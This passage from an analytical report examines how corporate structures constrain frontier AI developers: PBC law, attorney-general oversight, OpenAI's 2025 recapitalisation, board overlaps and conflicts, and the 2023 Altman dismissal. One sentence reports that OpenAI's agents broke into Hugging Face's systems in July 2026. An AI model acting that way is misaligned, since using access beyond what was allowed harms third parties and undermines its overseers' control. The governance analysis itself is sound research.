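The 1997 theory predicts devotion to the organisation, and an example with invented figures shows why that may not protect anyone else. A company worth $100 billion has finished a model and can release it now or test it for another month. Releasing it now would earn the company an extra $500 million and give users another $500 million in benefits, but it would also add a 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident that destroys the company and does $2 trillion of damage to other people.

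The expected cost of early release to the company is $100 million, far less than the extra $500 million, so a manager devoted to the company will release the model. The expected damage to everyone else is $2 billion, four times what users gain, so a manager devoted to the public will wait. The first manager need not be greedy and would release the model even without owning shares. The managers choose differently because a company can't lose more than everything it has, however much harm it causes.

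Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, described the same trade-off to Time in 2024. He said that having the best model on the market early brings a clear economic advantage, while more time for testing gives researchers more confidence that a launch is safe. He called the two "at least theoretically in tension".

Protecting shareholders and protecting the public often require the same decisions. Weiss notes that unsafe products bring lawsuits, bad publicity and attention from regulators, which can badly hurt a young company. A manager loyal to shareholders therefore has good reason to prevent harms that customers would notice and courts could trace to the company. That reason is weakest for rare disasters too large for any company to pay for, the kind that most worries AI developers' own leaders.

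Promises to give money away don't close this gap. Anthropic's founders say they will give away 80% of their wealth, and the company has promised at least 5% of its shares to a fund for the public's benefit, according to ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). These promises are evidence against simple greed. But the gifts will be worth more if the company is worth more, so even a founder who cares only about the good the money will do has a reason to want the company to grow.

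### What the directors of a public benefit corporation must do

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations (PBCs). A Delaware company becomes a PBC by naming at least one specific public benefit in its certificate of incorporation. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter defines a public benefit as any positive effect, or reduction of a negative effect, on people, communities or interests other than shareholders as shareholders. Artistic, economic and technological effects all count, so almost any business could name one.

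The directors must then balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the named benefit. The law does not rank the three, so a board could comply whether it usually put safety or profit first.

Directors also have wide discretion over each decision. They satisfy their duties if they are well informed, have no conflict of interest, and avoid choices so bad that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares in the company counts as a conflict only if it would at an ordinary company. If directors without a conflict fail to balance the interests at all, the law does not treat this as disloyalty or bad faith unless the certificate provides otherwise. This matters because Delaware companies can excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith.

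If a PBC's directors release a model after reading a report on its dangers, outside researchers who consider the release reckless cannot sue to enforce the balancing requirement. Directors owe no duty to people just because they have an interest in the public benefit or are affected by the company's conduct. Only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can bring such a case. At a listed company, the threshold is 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

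In a private company worth $1 trillion, a 2% holding is worth $20 billion, but if the company lists its shares, the threshold falls to $2 million. Anthropic's listing would therefore make such cases possible for far more investors. It would not give them much reason to sue, since a shareholder who forced the company to give up profit for the public's sake would usually lose money. Ordinary companies have no minimum holding for suits that shareholders bring on the company's behalf, as Open Casebook, a collection of legal teaching materials, points out. It is therefore harder to qualify to sue over a PBC's mission than over ordinary mismanagement. Weiss reports that no shareholder is known to have tried to enforce a PBC's mission this way in Delaware.

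At least every two years, a PBC must send its shareholders a statement on its progress towards the public benefit. The board chooses the objectives and the standards for measuring progress, supplies facts based on those standards, and assesses the company's success. The company has to publish the statement, or use an outside standard or certifier, only if its own certificate of incorporation or bylaws require it. The public therefore has no easy way to find out whether a private company has sent the statement.

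A company can also stop being a PBC. Delaware used to set special voting rules for certain amendments and mergers, and Justia's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017), an archived copy of the code, lists a section on them. The Delaware Code no longer contains those rules, so general corporate law applies. Normally the board proposes an amendment and the holders of a majority of the voting shares must approve it, unless the certificate requires a larger vote. xAI, which began as a benefit corporation in Nevada, has given up that status.

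### Does the legal form make a difference?

The argument for the PBC form is that it gives directors more freedom to be careful. Israel told Time that shareholders would find it harder to sue Anthropic's board for putting safety ahead of profit. The difference is clearest when someone offers to buy the company. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, said in the ABC News report that Elon Musk's offer for Twitter was so high that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought him the wrong person to run a public forum. Shareholders who sell for cash can't benefit from the company's later caution, so an ordinary board generally has to pursue the best price. A PBC's directors could lawfully refuse a high offer from a reckless buyer.

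Weiss thinks that, outside a sale, PBC status adds little beyond protecting directors from lawsuits they were already unlikely to face. An ordinary company's directors can already spend money on safety if they can plausibly argue that it will pay off in the long run, and courts rarely second-guess them. Start-up investors also seldom sue founders, because other founders might then refuse their money.

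The same freedom allows a board to do very little for the public. Israel described the form as "a flexibility, not a mandate" and knew of no way for the public to sue. McDonnell and Rozenshtein argue in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (2024) that benefit corporations rely on statements of purpose, directors' duties and disclosure, and that none of these would do much to stop a company from using the public as a pretext. They put more weight on who chooses the directors.

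A vague purpose makes such a pretext hard to expose. A board could cite humanity's long-term benefit as a reason to hold a model back, or to release it early because medical discoveries would come sooner or a less careful rival would lose ground. A court could hardly call either decision irrational. PBC law therefore suits a company whose managers really are stewards. If they are not, the public, like the principal who trusted the wrong manager, has no way to remove them.

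### Charities and attorneys general

A charity has no owners, and its beneficiaries are often too numerous or too loosely defined to go to court themselves. American states therefore let the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, act for them. The attorney general is the nearest thing in American law to someone who can sue on humanity's behalf, and this role extends to OpenAI because a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company. The foundation appoints all the operating company's directors and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

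In April 2025, opponents of OpenAI's restructuring plan appealed to the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* identified the public as the beneficiaries of the charity that controlled OpenAI, and argued that the charity would violate its duty to them by giving up that control. The signatories included three Nobel laureates, leading AI researchers and legal scholars, but they could only ask the two officials to act. Both officials reached agreements with OpenAI later that year, and Not For Private Gain's *November update* lists their oversight of the charity's control over the company among the safeguards that survived.

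Attorneys general do not oversee PBCs in this way, so nobody plays the same role for Anthropic's public purpose. Even for charities, enforcement is often weak, with limited resources and infrequent action, according to research by Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg that Weiss cites. An attorney general also answers to one state, while most of the people OpenAI says it serves live in other countries. If the attorney general does nothing, a charity's directors have less to fear than a company's, because no shareholders can vote them out.

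### What a guardian can do when the company needs money

Weiss argues that even a mission guardian with perfect motives and full legal control may have to give way to people who supply money, computing power or talent. In his example, a guardian controls a start-up about to release its first product. A safety feature would raise the product's value to society by 10 but make it somewhat less profitable. The company's only investor threatens to withdraw all funding unless the product comes out immediately, without the feature. If the company closes, the value to society is zero.

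| Product's value without the feature | Value with the feature | What a free guardian does | What the guardian does under pressure | Society's loss from the pressure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −15 | −5 | Releases nothing (0) | Releases nothing (0) | 0 |
| −5 | 5 | Adds the feature and releases (5) | Releases nothing (0) | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | Adds the feature and releases (15) | Releases without the feature (5) | 10 |

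In the last row, the guardian gives in because a less safe product is still better for society than no product, so giving in doesn't prove that the guardian is corrupt. A guardian who cares about a product's benefits is therefore also easier to pressure than one who cares only about its dangers.

Weiss considers guardians of the second kind harmful because they would block products that do more good than harm. But his example suggests that some stubbornness is useful. The investor would rather sell a slightly less profitable product than lose everything, so the investor's threat works only if the investor expects the guardian to back down. A guardian with a reputation for refusing, or a law requiring the feature, could secure the full 15.

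Good motives don't guarantee good judgement either. Weiss distinguishes harm caused by conflicting interests from harm caused by incompetence, and guardians are selected mainly to reduce the first. Founders who have spent years on a technology usually understand it better than part-time outsiders. If a system selects targets for nuclear missiles, losing control of it would clearly be catastrophic, but it is hard to judge whether that might happen. A guardian may wrongly overrule the engineers out of distrust, or miss a real danger by depending on them. Outsiders are at less of a disadvantage when the technology is simple and its social effects are hard to foresee, as with software that picks people's music.

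Limiting investors' profits, as OpenAI once did, can also backfire by giving investors a financial reason to oppose safety measures. Weiss imagines two shareholders who each own half of a company worth $100 million, one of whom can receive at most $50 million. A proposed safety feature is equally likely to raise the company's value to $120 million, by preventing lawsuits, or lower it to $90 million. The uncapped shareholder would receive $60 million or $45 million, an average gain of $2.5 million, and supports the feature. The capped shareholder would receive $50 million or $45 million, an average loss of $2.5 million, and has reason to oppose it.

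Profit caps may not influence large technology companies much. Weiss cites a survey of 79 corporate investment arms in which only 11% put financial returns ahead of strategic aims, which can include early access to a start-up's technology. Such an investor could press for a faster release even if its profits were capped.

Weiss concludes that these structures are fragile but not worthless. They are more likely to work when a company depends less on outside money and computing power and its guardians are exceptionally competent. He warns against making them a model for all AI start-ups, because investors and founders may avoid companies they can't control, and useful products would then arrive later or not at all. If the leaders of the frontier developers are right about the risk of catastrophe, some delay may be worth accepting, but Weiss's analysis gives little reason to expect that a guardian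 could impose it on a company that is running out of money.

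## Does nonprofit control bind OpenAI?

OpenAI is the clearest test of whether a charity can restrain a frontier developer, because a charity has controlled its business from the start. OpenAI's leaders have changed the terms of that control twice, in 2019 and 2025, both times citing the need for capital as a main reason.

### From charity to capped profit

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a charity in December 2015. In the founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) hoped to become an institution that could "prioritize a good outcome for all over its own self-interest", which is close to a definition of stewardship. Donors promised $1 billion, but OpenAI (2024) reported cash donations of $137 million.

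By 2019 OpenAI expected to need about $10 billion to build AGI, so it set up a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a cap, and anything above it would go to the nonprofit. The first investors' returns were capped at 100 times their investment, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion.

OpenAI (2019) described further safeguards. Investors and employees signed agreements that the company's duty to its charter came first, even if this cost them their whole stake. Only a minority of the charity's directors could own stakes in the subsidiary, and only directors without a stake could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. The voting rule did not cover directors' stakes in other companies that might do business with OpenAI, which later became a problem.

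### The plan to end nonprofit control

OpenAI kept its 2019 structure after the board's failed attempt to dismiss Altman in November 2023, but abandoned it when it next sought capital. In December 2024 it proposed a public benefit corporation that would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the charity worked on health care, education and science. OpenAI explained that investors wanted ordinary shares, and that the existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of those financing the mission, a restriction that had been a main purpose of the 2019 design.

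Investors in OpenAI's two most recent funding rounds could reportedly reclaim $26.6 billion plus interest if the company did not end nonprofit control by certain deadlines, according to Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*. Weiss describes this kind of pressure on guardians.

In May 2025, OpenAI dropped a plan by the charity's directors to give up their power over the business. OpenAI (2025) said it decided to keep the charity in control after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had begun reviewing the plan the previous October. Both attorneys general were in a position to object when the directors changed course.

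Investors were more tolerant of nonprofit control than the threat implied. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, while the charity was still in charge (Not For Private Gain, 2026). Investors may have cared more about the profit caps, which OpenAI abolished when it restructured. Altman argued that the caps had made sense when one AGI project might dominate, but not with many strong competitors.

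### The October 2025 recapitalisation

OpenAI completed the change on 28 October 2025. The charity became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. According to OpenAI, the Foundation received 26% of the shares, then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation also received a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years.

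The Foundation owns 26% of the company, which would not normally be enough to choose the whole board. It can do so because it also holds special Class N shares, which carry the power to appoint directors. Its control therefore doesn't depend on how many ordinary shares it keeps.

Critics disputed whether a 26% stake was fair compensation for what the charity gave up. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reported the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's argument that a fair deal would have left the charity with more than half the shares. The new terms are better for the charity if OpenAI becomes a very successful ordinary company, and worse if AGI makes it far richer than any company has ever been. To illustrate with invented figures, if investors' caps added up to $1 trillion and the company eventually paid out exactly that much, the charity would have received nothing under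 the old terms but would get $260 billion under the new ones. If the company paid out $10 trillion, the charity would have received $9 trillion under the old terms but would get $2.6 trillion plus the value of the warrant under the new ones.

### What Delaware and California required

Jennings acts for OpenAI's beneficiaries, who are "all of humanity" according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). She obtained commitments in return for not objecting to the deal. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, obtained similar but more detailed commitments in a signed agreement, the *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The table gives the agreement's main terms.

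| What OpenAI agreed to | Who can check it |
| --- | --- |
| The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. | The attorney general, who gets 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to give up its appointment right |
| Company directors consider only the mission when they deal with safety and security. | The attorney general can ask at regular meetings, but no outsider routinely sees the board's reasoning |
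| The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand safeguards or halt a release. | The attorney general, who receives the contract that gives the committee its approval right |
| The committee's chair sits only on the Foundation's board, and at least one more director does so within a year. | Anyone |
| Most company directors are independent. | The company's own board decides who counts as independent |
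| The company gives the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. | The Foundation's board has the final say if the two disagree |
| The company publishes a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. | Anyone |

The second commitment goes well beyond ordinary benefit-corporation law, which lets directors balance safety against profit as they see fit. In the earlier example of a company deciding whether to test a model for another month, OpenAI's directors could not consider the extra $500 million that an early release would earn. But this applies only if they agree that the decision concerns safety, and Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not published how it interprets that term.

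The committee also has broad power on paper. It can stop a release even if the model's measured risk is within the company's own limits. Its chair may attend every meeting of the company's board and must receive the same information as the directors.

Enforcement is more limited. Only California and OpenAI are parties to the memorandum, and a San Francisco court would settle any dispute between them. The Foundation's board can choose to give up its Class N shares. The attorney general would get advance notice of a change of control and could hire experts at the Foundation's expense, but the memorandum gives him no veto. To block the change, he would have to rely on his general powers over charities, which he expressly reserved.

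California also has an economic interest in OpenAI. According to the memorandum, the company brings the state thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year in economic benefits, and the first commitment listed is to keep the headquarters there. Officials who want the company to stay have some reason not to push it too hard. Even so, Not For Private Gain, which had opposed the restructuring, judged in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) that the result was a substantial improvement on the first plan.

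### The word "safely"

The *OpenAI Report Card*, which other critics published around the first anniversary of the agreements, treats the shorter wording in OpenAI's tax form as removing safety from its mission. But OpenAI promised California that the mission in the Foundation's certificate of incorporation would stay the same, and Jennings's office describes that mission as including the "safe development and distribution" of AGI.

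The word "safely" has also disappeared from OpenAI's account of its founding. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) and Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, both quoted the 2015 announcement as calling for AI to be as widely distributed "as is possible safely". The copy now on OpenAI's website reads "as possible". Neither change alters anyone's legal duties, so how the Foundation uses its powers is much better evidence of its commitment to safety.

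### Has the Foundation used its power?

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the charity's control "illusory" when the deal closed, because he saw no evidence that the charity had ever imposed its values on the business. Some evidence has since emerged from testimony in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice made a formal request to delay a model. He said that its requests for more information had also delayed other models, and that the company had not resisted.

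This account of delays is the best public evidence that nonprofit control constrains OpenAI, but it leaves out when they happened, how long they lasted and what they cost. The committee had these powers before the restructuring, so the delays may predate the new agreements. The lack of resistance could mean that managers respect the committee, or that the committee has never asked for anything expensive.

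The committee may also lack the means to find problems on its own. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that any staff work full-time on overseeing the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026 and still had no chief executive in September. When a lawyer asked Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, whether the Foundation employed AI safety researchers, he replied that it was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company "ensures safety". The question was about research, so he wasn't denying that the Foundation oversees the company. But a committee that depends on the company for information and technical analysis can easily miss problems that managers have missed or would rather not discuss.

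After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation. By September, OpenAI had not said publicly what the committee had known about earlier warning signs. California's attorney general has opened his own investigation, according to the Report Card.

### Two boards with nine directors in common

In early 2026, seven of the OpenAI Foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board. In July, OpenAI added David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the bank BNY, to both boards. On 9 September the Foundation announced that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had joined its board but not the company's. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors now serve on both boards, so the number of shared directors rose in a year when OpenAI was supposed to be separating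 the boards further.

Christiano's appointment meets Delaware's condition that at least two Foundation directors not serve on the company's board. California's slightly different wording calls for "at least one current NFP director" besides Kolter to serve only on the nonprofit's board, and OpenAI had written that a second Foundation director would "transition" to that position. Adding Christiano as a new director left nine people on both boards, whereas moving an existing director would have reduced the overlap. The Report Card accepts that OpenAI met the requirement but calls it the bare minimum, done at the last minute. The complaint about timing is a little unfair, since the deadline was still seven weeks away. Christiano also brings technical knowledge that part-time guardians often lack.

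OpenAI says it shares directors to avoid "fragmented governance" and keep the mission and commercial success advancing together. Shared directors do learn more about the business, but they also have to approve a strategy as company directors and then judge it as guardians of the mission. Until Christiano arrived, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board, so every other member of the safety committee was a director of the company it reviewed. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on how their two sets of duties differ, and the company's own compliance chief helps deliver that training.

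By Hansmann and Thomsen's measure of managerial distance, OpenAI's Foundation is very close to its company. Company directors hold no more than a quarter of the foundation's board seats at the Danish companies with the highest returns, compared with 82% at OpenAI. OpenAI would earn a point on the Danish index for having outside owners and probably another for its broad charitable purpose, but none for separate boards or for controlling several companies.

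The Danish comparison gives reason to worry about OpenAI's boards, but not enough evidence to predict what they will do. Hansmann and Thomsen measured profit, and detached directors in Denmark may have helped mainly by insisting on better financial results. OpenAI's nonprofit directors might instead have to insist on decisions that reduce profit. Still, directors who sit on both boards are likely to find it even harder to judge their own decisions when halting a release would cost the company billions of dollars.

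### The Foundation's money

At the end of 2025, the Foundation held $140.2 billion in OpenAI shares and $26.8 billion in rights to shares, a total of about $167 billion. This made it the largest American charity by estimated assets, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations that year, roughly $1 for every $4,000 it held.

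That ratio makes the Foundation look less generous than it was. The Foundation started 2025 with only $14 million on hand and received its new stake in late October. It cannot spend shares without selling them or borrowing against them. Giving has since increased, with $1 billion in grants approved and several hundred million dollars paid out over eight months of 2026, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). In *Built to benefit everyone* (2025), Taylor also announced a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI, but set no deadline.

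Even $1 billion is well under 1% of the Foundation's assets. American private foundations must distribute about 5% of their assets a year. The OpenAI Foundation is legally exempt because it is not a private foundation, but 5% of its assets would be more than $8 billion. Not For Private Gain finds the pace odd because Altman said in August that he expected OpenAI to have a system he would call AGI by the end of the year. Money meant to prepare society for AGI is more useful if spent before AGI arrives. But a new organisation with few staff could easily waste billions by spending them in a hurry.

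The source of the Foundation's wealth may matter more for safety than the size of its grants. A 1% fall in the value of its shares would cost it about $1.4 billion, more than all the grants it approved in those eight months. On safety questions, the company's directors are not allowed to consider shareholders' financial interests, including the Foundation's. But a director who believes the Foundation's money will cure diseases could see a higher share price as part of the mission. A shared interest in profit aligns Danish foundations with other investors, but it is a weakness in a foundation whose job is sometimes to say no.

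### Stakes in companies that deal with OpenAI

Some of OpenAI's leaders have financial interests that the Foundation's structure does nothing to align with the mission. Before Christiano joined, Not For Private Gain counted six of the Foundation's ten directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market:

- Altman has investments in several of OpenAI's partners and suppliers.
- Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots using OpenAI's models.
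- Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major OpenAI customer.
- Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres.
- Vélez and Vince run banks that buy OpenAI's services.

The Report Card gives larger figures, drawing partly on documents from the Musk case. It puts Altman's stakes at more than $2 billion across roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI. About $1.7 billion of that is in Helion, a fusion company that was discussing selling power to OpenAI. The Report Card also says that OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras about two months after the California agreement, and that Altman, D'Angelo and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, all owned Cerebras shares.

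Altman took no shares in OpenAI Group, according to Transformer. His outside holdings weaken what would otherwise be good evidence of a steward's motives, since few chief executives of such valuable companies own none of the equity. A shareholder in one of OpenAI's suppliers gains when OpenAI pays more for chips or electricity, and this conflict of interest can harm OpenAI's investors as well as its mission.

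The Report Card calls these arrangements self-dealing. The stakes establish a motive, but not that OpenAI overpaid or that the people with stakes took part in the decisions. OpenAI describes every Foundation director it lists, except Altman, as independent. It also promised California conflict-of-interest policies and three board committees made up only of independent directors. As of September, Not For Private Gain had found no public confirmation of who sat on those committees, and the policies' details were not public either. The 2019 rule on voting was easier for outsiders to understand because it depended on whether a director had a stake in the subsidiary.

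### What the Musk verdict left open

Musk accused OpenAI and Altman of abandoning the founding mission in favour of commercial interests, especially through the partnership with Microsoft, and sought $150 billion. OpenAI replied that a pure charity could never have raised enough money to build advanced AI, and that Musk had supported commercial structures while he was involved. *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reports that the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers then dismissed the case.

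The jury's finding was about whether the lawsuit was filed in time, so it did not settle whether OpenAI had broken its promises. Time limits are a particular problem when an organisation changes gradually. Each step may seem too small to sue over, and the deadline for challenging the important steps may have passed by the time the whole change is obvious.

Musk had also asked California's attorney general for relator status, which would have let him sue on the state's behalf. The attorney general refused, according to OpenAI's court filing, *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). Other people who think the Foundation has neglected its mission need the same permission to sue, so enforcement still depends mainly on the two attorneys general.

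### The planned share offering

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told employees in August 2026 that the company would go public in 2027 or sooner. According to the Report Card, ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, to examine OpenAI's plans. Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* reported that they want investors to see any conflicts of interest and transactions involving executives. That disclosure could settle some questions about Altman's investments.

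Selling shares to the public would not necessarily end the Foundation's control. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to create most new kinds of shares that carry a vote on directors, so public investors could own much of the company without being able to choose its board. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the safety committee's contractual rights will remain in force after the listing. The Foundation can insist on keeping both, but nine of its eleven directors also sit on the board of the company that wants to sell the shares.

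## What did OpenAI's 2023 board crisis show?

OpenAI's nonprofit directors have dismissed a chief executive only once, when they removed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. By the following Tuesday they had agreed to take him back, although no investor or employee had the legal power to overrule them. The episode is therefore the best test so far of how much a board can do with its formal power to protect a company's mission when the company's staff and largest investor oppose its use.

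### The board's power on paper

The board had six members at the start of that week. Three were executives: Altman; Greg Brockman, the president and board chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The others were Adam D'Angelo of Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. According to OpenAI (2023), these three independent directors held no shares in the company, and the board governed all of OpenAI's activities. The board also chose its own new members.

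The board had six members, so the independent directors needed Sutskever's vote to reach a majority of four. He had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year, according to *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, his sworn testimony from October 2025. He said it was not feasible until several directors had left and the majority was "not obviously friendly" with Altman.

### What the public saw

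On Friday 17 November, the board announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that it had lost confidence in him. It gave no example. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The directors also removed Brockman as chair but expected him to stay as president. TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman’s Removal* reported that he quit that afternoon. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) reported that three more people had left, including the director of research.

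Field's *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* describes an online campaign by hundreds of employees for Altman's return that spread over the weekend of 18 and 19 November. On Sunday the board said it stood by its decision to remove Altman because his lack of transparency had undermined its ability to supervise the company. It replaced Murati, who had been trying to rehire Altman, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch.

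By Monday 20 November, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. Employees signed a letter threatening to take the jobs unless the board resigned. Fried and Reiter report that 700 of 770 employees signed, while Field counts more than 750 signatures within days. Sutskever also signed, and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

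The board agreed on Tuesday 21 November to rehire Altman and Brockman. Shear had threatened to resign unless the directors gave him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Altman formally returned on 29 November. In a message to staff, published in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*, he said that OpenAI had not lost a single employee.

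### What the directors were relying on

The public learned much more from Musk's lawsuit, which a jury rejected in 2026 because he had sued too late. The independent directors had asked Sutskever for evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent it by disappearing email and did not include Altman because he expected that Altman, if he knew about the discussions, would "find a way to make them disappear".

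Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever admitted in his deposition that he had not checked her claims with the other people involved. In one section of the memo, Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about a colleague's opinion on a safety review, but Sutskever had not asked the colleague and did not know whether the model, GPT-4 Turbo, had been through the review. He also named several people the board might want to interview, but he recalled no discussion among the directors about speaking to them.

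Second-hand claims can still be true, and Murati later testified that Altman had made an untrue statement about safety review, according to The Verge. The directors also had their own grievances. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Toner described concerns about Altman's "honesty and candor" and his resistance to oversight. McCauley said that Altman had misled another director about whether she wanted Toner off the board, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

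Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" when OpenAI released ChatGPT without telling it. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* notes that she works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, so she was not a neutral witness. But her account resembles that of the directors who dismissed Altman.

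### The WilmerHale review

In December 2023 two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. In March 2024 OpenAI published only a summary of their findings.

WilmerHale traced the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the board. It found that the decision was not prompted by concerns about safety, security, the speed of development, OpenAI's finances or the company's statements to investors and customers. It also found that the directors had acted within their powers, but had moved quickly, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to answer their concerns. WilmerHale concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

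That last finding does not rule out that the board had good reason to dismiss Altman. A board can reasonably dismiss an executive it no longer believes, even if nothing obliges it to. WilmerHale also found that the board's original announcement had accurately described its reasons. That confirms what the directors believed, but the published summary includes no finding on whether Altman had misled them.

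Taylor and Summers had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back, so they had some reason to want the matter closed. Sutskever testified that he knew of nothing that cast doubt on their independence. Outsiders would need the full report to judge how the lawyers weighed the evidence.

### Where the witnesses disagree

Witnesses still disagree about Altman's honesty. He testified that he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" and called the dismissal an "incredible betrayal", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Taylor said Altman had been forthright with him and the other directors. But Taylor joined after the crisis, so he can speak only about how Altman treated the new board. Altman could have become more open, or the new board could have had less reason to clash with him.

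The disagreement about safety is partly about what the word means. Fried and Reiter write that the board acted "apparently in part for safety-related reasons", which seems to contradict WilmerHale. The testimony suggests that the directors doubted Altman's honesty rather than objecting to a particular dangerous product. They needed the truth about safety reviews, among other things, because a board can't judge whether a model is safe to release if it can't trust the person who reports on the tests.

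Murati's role is less clear. Isaac (2024) reported that she had taken concerns about Altman to the board in the weeks before his dismissal, and Toner testified that her information was a significant factor in the decision. Murati said her concerns were entirely about management, that she had wanted Altman to stay, and that she had pressed the directors for a fuller justification. She was also the first to sign the staff letter. Toner complained that Murati waited to see which side would prevail and didn't realize that her own choice could influence the outcome.

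Sutskever testified that the directors held a call with Anthropic's leaders that weekend about merging the two companies, with Anthropic taking charge. He opposed the idea and recalled Toner as the most supportive director, but he did not know which side had proposed it. The talks ended almost at once. If his recollection is right, the directors were looking for a way to put OpenAI under people they trusted more, but had not arranged one before they fired Altman.

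### A board that could dismiss but not supervise

Agency theorists would expect much of this. The directors depended on the chief executive for information, came to distrust what he told them, and had little power over him except to dismiss him. McCauley testified that OpenAI's structure depended on its leaders keeping the board informed, according to Piedmont Exedra. She had been "cautiously optimistic" about that structure when she joined in 2018, because it was supposed to resist pressure from investors.

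But the directors also did little of the monitoring they could have done. Before the dismissal, they could have hired lawyers to do some of the investigating that WilmerHale did afterwards. That would have meant telling more people, and Sutskever feared that Altman would stop it if he found out. Secrecy helped the directors reach a vote, but it left them with untested evidence and few allies.

The independent directors also lacked the practical power to make the decision last. Even after Sutskever changed sides, they held three of the four remaining votes and could legally have refused to rehire Altman, but they could not force employees to stay. Microsoft could offer those employees jobs and already had rights to OpenAI's technology. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that Microsoft began planning almost immediately to take in OpenAI's leaders and much of its staff, according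 to The American Bazaar.

Weiss's imaginary guardian can always prevent harm by letting the company close, but OpenAI's directors could not count on this. When executives told them that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, Toner replied, as Sutskever remembers it, that destroying it would be consistent with the mission. Her answer makes sense if closing OpenAI would have stopped dangerous work, but most of the researchers would probably have carried on at Microsoft, where no charity could restrain them.

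### Did sudden control break a relationship of trust?

A stewardship theorist could instead say that Altman was leading an organisation devoted to a shared mission when the board, without warning or a hearing, treated him as an untrustworthy agent. The 1997 theory predicts that a steward treated this way will feel betrayed, and Altman used that word. During the crisis he texted Murati that he was "still willing to just walk away if that helps". This message is better evidence of his motives than his public statements, because he did not know that a court would later publish it.

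Other evidence from that weekend fits stewardship less well. McCauley testified that directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Altman also told Murati that he and Nadella had rejected a new board D'Angelo was trying to arrange. Altman and other insiders then asked Microsoft about possible directors. A manager who accepts oversight might reasonably object to a process he considers unfair, but Altman went further by helping to choose the people who would supervise him.

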